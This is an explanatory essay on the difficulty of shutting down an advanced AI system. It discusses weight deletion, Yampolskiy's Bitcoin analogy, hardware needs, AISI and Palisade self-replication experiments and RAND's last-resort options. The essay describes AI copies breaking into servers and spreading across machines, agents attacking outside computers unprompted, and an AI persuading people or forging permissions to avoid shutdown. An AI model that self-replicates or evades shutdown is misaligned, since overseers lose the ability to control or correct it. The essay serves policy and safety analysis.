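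Deleting the weights is much harder, because one surviving file is enough to bring the system back. Mistral couldn't delete Large 4 now, for example, because its weights are public. A secret model has fewer copies, but Barnett points out that a government that had deleted them all might be unable to prove it to its rivals. As a last resort, countries that didn't trust each other's monitoring could power off their AI chips and let rival inspectors check. That would prevent a restart on those chips, but it would also end their useful work.

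*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers what to do with equipment that responders have disabled to contain an AI system. After the emergency, people would be very tempted to switch everything back on, because any surviving copy of the system would probably keep quiet. Replacing the equipment would be much safer, but is unlikely unless the damage has already been close to existential.

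The table gives a rough idea of how hard each act would be.

| Form | Stop the running copies | Cut power or network | Delete the weights | Prevent a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large site | easy for the operator | easy, in one place | feasible if no file has left the site | fairly easy, since few other sites are big enough |
| Many datacentres | easy for the owner, hard for others | dozens of places, perhaps in several countries | harder, since each site may have a full set | fairly easy while few companies own such networks |
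| Many copies | hard, since other copies can take over the work | easy in known datacentres, hard on scattered machines | fails if one set survives | hard if an ordinary server can run a copy |
| One small machine | easy once somebody finds it | pull the plug | hard, since the file fits on a cheap disk | very hard, since any similar machine will do |

The first row applies if the system needs most of its site to run. If it needed the site only for training, the finished model could run in far more places, and the last two rows would describe it better.

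Even a simple shutdown takes time and agreement. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a system can become powerful too quickly for anyone with access to the switch to react. It also asks who "we" are in the claim that we could just unplug it. For example, a hospital that relies on the system may not agree with a government that wants to shut it down out of fear.

Stopping a system doesn't undo what it has done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in. If people and other programs have already acted on a system's output, the process may continue without it.

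### Viruses and Bitcoin

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has long warned about superintelligence, thinks it is silly to expect an off switch to work. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes his challenge to people who disagree: "Turn off Bitcoin network. Go ahead, I'll wait". He makes the same point about computer viruses.

Neither a computer virus nor Bitcoin has a central machine that could be switched off. Each computer infected with a virus can infect others, so cleaning 99% of them still leaves a source for the next outbreak. Bitcoin runs on computers in many countries, which all keep the same record of payments, so if a government shuts down the ones on its territory, the rest carry on. Many participants also earn money from Bitcoin, which gives them a reason to resist a shutdown. Unlike a virus or Bitcoin, a superintelligent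 system could think. It could copy itself before anybody tried to stop it, put the copies where they were hardest to reach, and change its plans when one of them stopped responding.

A superintelligent system could also get help from people. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the ILOVEYOU virus, which spread because people opened attachments despite warnings not to. A capable AI could persuade a curious hobbyist to run its code again, or convince an administrator that it was safe to leave on.

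Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) proposed that humanity should develop the ability to switch off any superintelligent system that breaks the law, partly as a deterrent. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yampolskiy's remark about Bitcoin, since people could prepare a switch in advance that they couldn't improvise later. But the deterrent would work only if the system cared about being switched off and believed the switch would reach all its copies.

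### Where a stray copy could run

The comparison with computer viruses and Bitcoin is imperfect because both can run on ordinary computers. A virus is tiny and can run on almost any computer without the owner noticing, and an ordinary PC can keep Bitcoin's records. A large AI model, however, needs expensive chips, a lot of electricity and regular repairs.

Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities less widely than it might seem. Running the model at scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large clusters and are too expensive for most people. Governments can therefore still intervene through whoever owns the chips. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI system is relatively straightforward if it has stayed inside datacentres, but would be much harder, and may be technically impossible,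 if it is running on personal computers.

The strength of this reply depends on how much memory one copy of the model needs, which varies with the model's size. The table assumes H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each and uses the rental prices in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). It allows little or no room for working memory, so the real requirements would be somewhat higher.

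| Model | Weights | Chips to hold one copy | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model | 72 TB | 900 H100s | $54,000–86,000 |
| Mistral's Large 4 | 1.05 TB | 14 H100s | $840–1,340 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | two H100s | $120–190 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | about 54 GB at 16 bits | one A100, an older chip | $24–48 |

A stray copy of the largest model could run in very few places, because it would need 900 chips with fast links between them. Somebody would notice if those chips were suddenly busy or if the rent went unpaid. Transferring the weights at 10 gigabits per second would take 16 hours. If each chip failed once a year on average, one would fail about every ten hours, and a technician would have to fix the failures that a restart didn't.

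The smallest model in the table could run almost anywhere. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a gaming graphics card. Someone with a home connection of 100 megabits per second could download it in 20 minutes.

So the reply gets weaker as models shrink. The 72-trillion-parameter model would have to shrink about 110-fold to fit on a single server with eight H100s. That would take two years if the number of parameters needed for a given ability fell elevenfold a year, or nearly nine years if it fell 1.7-fold a year. After that, thousands of companies and universities would own a machine that could run it.

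Scarce hardware would still limit how many copies could run at once. If a system's strength came from having 100,000 copies, and only fifty could still run after a shutdown, it would be far weaker. It might recover, though, if those fifty could earn enough to rent more chips. Peer-to-peer networks, in which volunteers' machines work together without a central operator, could also make scattered hardware more useful. Kryś and colleagues report that developers are already working on ways to run models on such networks, which would leave no obvious person or place for a government to target.

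### Tests of self-replication

Experiments can partly answer whether a system could spread by itself. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of the tasks this would require, such as buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of its 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says this increase took "just two years", though it was closer to two and a half.

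AISI considers the models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. They were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at getting copies onto new machines and keeping them there, which matters most for surviving a shutdown. AISI also had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. It reported this before the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked outside computers on their own initiative, although attacking a website is not self-replication.

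In a newer experiment that tested the whole process, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research instructed models to break into a test server, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and start the new copy. Excluding runs in which models refused, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6. The Claude models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

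The copies could continue the process. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction, before the researchers stopped it. In a separate series with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, though the targets differed.

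A low success rate might not matter much if copies can keep trying. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in an isolated network with a model that ran on a single GPU. Individual attempts often failed, but the copies retried difficult machines until one copy succeeded, and no single machine was essential to the rest.

The test servers were much easier targets than real ones. Air and colleagues gave each server an easily exploited weakness and none of the usual defences, and told the model which machine to attack. A real system would have to find suitable machines itself, and few servers reachable from the internet have the right chips. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory.

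Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become almost 17 million in a day, more than the number of H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. The copies would run out of vulnerable machines with enough memory long before that. Speed would still help a system escape a shutdown. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect a break-in, and by then the copies might already be on most of the machines they could reach.

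### RAND's last resorts

If a dangerous system had already spread around the world, governments would have few good options. Vermeer (2025) examined three options for the American research organisation RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He chose measures that could have worldwide effects and the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

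The most destructive option for switching it off is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids. By one estimate, covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the effect on computers is uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding, for example, reduces the field inside tenfold, and large datacentres may be well shielded. The damage to the power supply could hurt people more than the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

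Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but industry, finance and emergency services all depend on it. It would also be hard, because blocking the main routes would require control of backbone companies in many countries at once. The United States has more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But a capable AI could probably use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only keep the copies from spreading or coordinating. People would still have to find and remove them, without the internet to help organise the search.

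Vermeer's third option is to use other AI programs against the system. One type, "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the system needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the system and delete them. Defenders would have an advantage because they could use whole datacentres, while the system would have to find computing power on scattered devices. But the hunter/killer AI might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too. The vermin should ideally have an off switch, but the system might discover and use it.

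Vermeer finds the AI tools more promising than the other two options, though still highly speculative, and concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on agreeing plans with other countries beforehand. His scenario is also extreme, because he assumes the AI can keep running without human maintenance. If the system's locations were known, he thinks cutting power to a group of datacentres or a region would probably be better.

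Governments would also have to work out what was happening before deciding what to do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

### Redundancy and concentration

Engineers have ordinary reasons to build systems that are hard to stop. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports simulations in which hardware failures left a single group of 2.4 million chips training only 42% of the time, even though it could carry on with fewer chips. With eight groups, at least some were training 99% of the time. The same design would protect a system against a deliberate shutdown. If a government cut the power to one of eight equal sites, the other seven would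 carry on, each with a full set of weights.

If an operator stopped the central program that merges the groups' work, the groups could continue training, but their weights would drift apart. The peer-to-peer networks that Kryś and colleagues describe would have no central program to stop, and a replacement machine would get what it needed from its neighbours.

A spread-out system isn't always hard to stop. Suppose 1,700 home computers run a model split into 32 parts, with about 53 computers holding each part. Shutting down the right 53, or 3% of the total, would stop the whole model, and if nobody had saved that part elsewhere, the part would be lost for good. Shutting down 53 machines at random would hardly disturb it. The difficulty of stopping a system depends more on how many complete sets of its weights exist, and who can find them, than on how many places its hardware is in.

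A system at one large site is easier to shut down, but it is also easier for an enemy to attack. A missile, a saboteur or a flood could destroy years of work if the owner kept no backup elsewhere. Vermeer left strikes on power plants and computing sites out of his main analysis because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale, but an attack on a single site wouldn't have to be global. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient. This could make a crisis less dangerous, since a rival has less reason to attack if one strike can't achieve much. But the same measures would make it harder for the country to shut down its own systems if they went wrong.

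Concentration also gives the owner power. If one company or government had the only superintelligence, it could easily switch the system off, but it would have the most to lose by doing so, and others might be unable to force it to. Kryś and colleagues mention cheap, collectively owned models as a possible way to keep people and countries from losing economic and political power, but they don't take a position on whether decentralisation would be good overall. There may be nobody with the authority to stop a model that everyone owns.

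An owner could combine some redundancy with a working off switch. Several sites could share the work, so that the system survived a fire at one of them, but each site could be designed to shut down unless it regularly received permission to continue from a group of people outside the company. Cutting a site's network connection would also shut it down, because the permission could no longer arrive. However, anyone who blocked the permission could stop the whole system. The design also would not stop someone from running weights already copied elsewhere, or stop a system capable enough to forge the permission or persuade people to give it.
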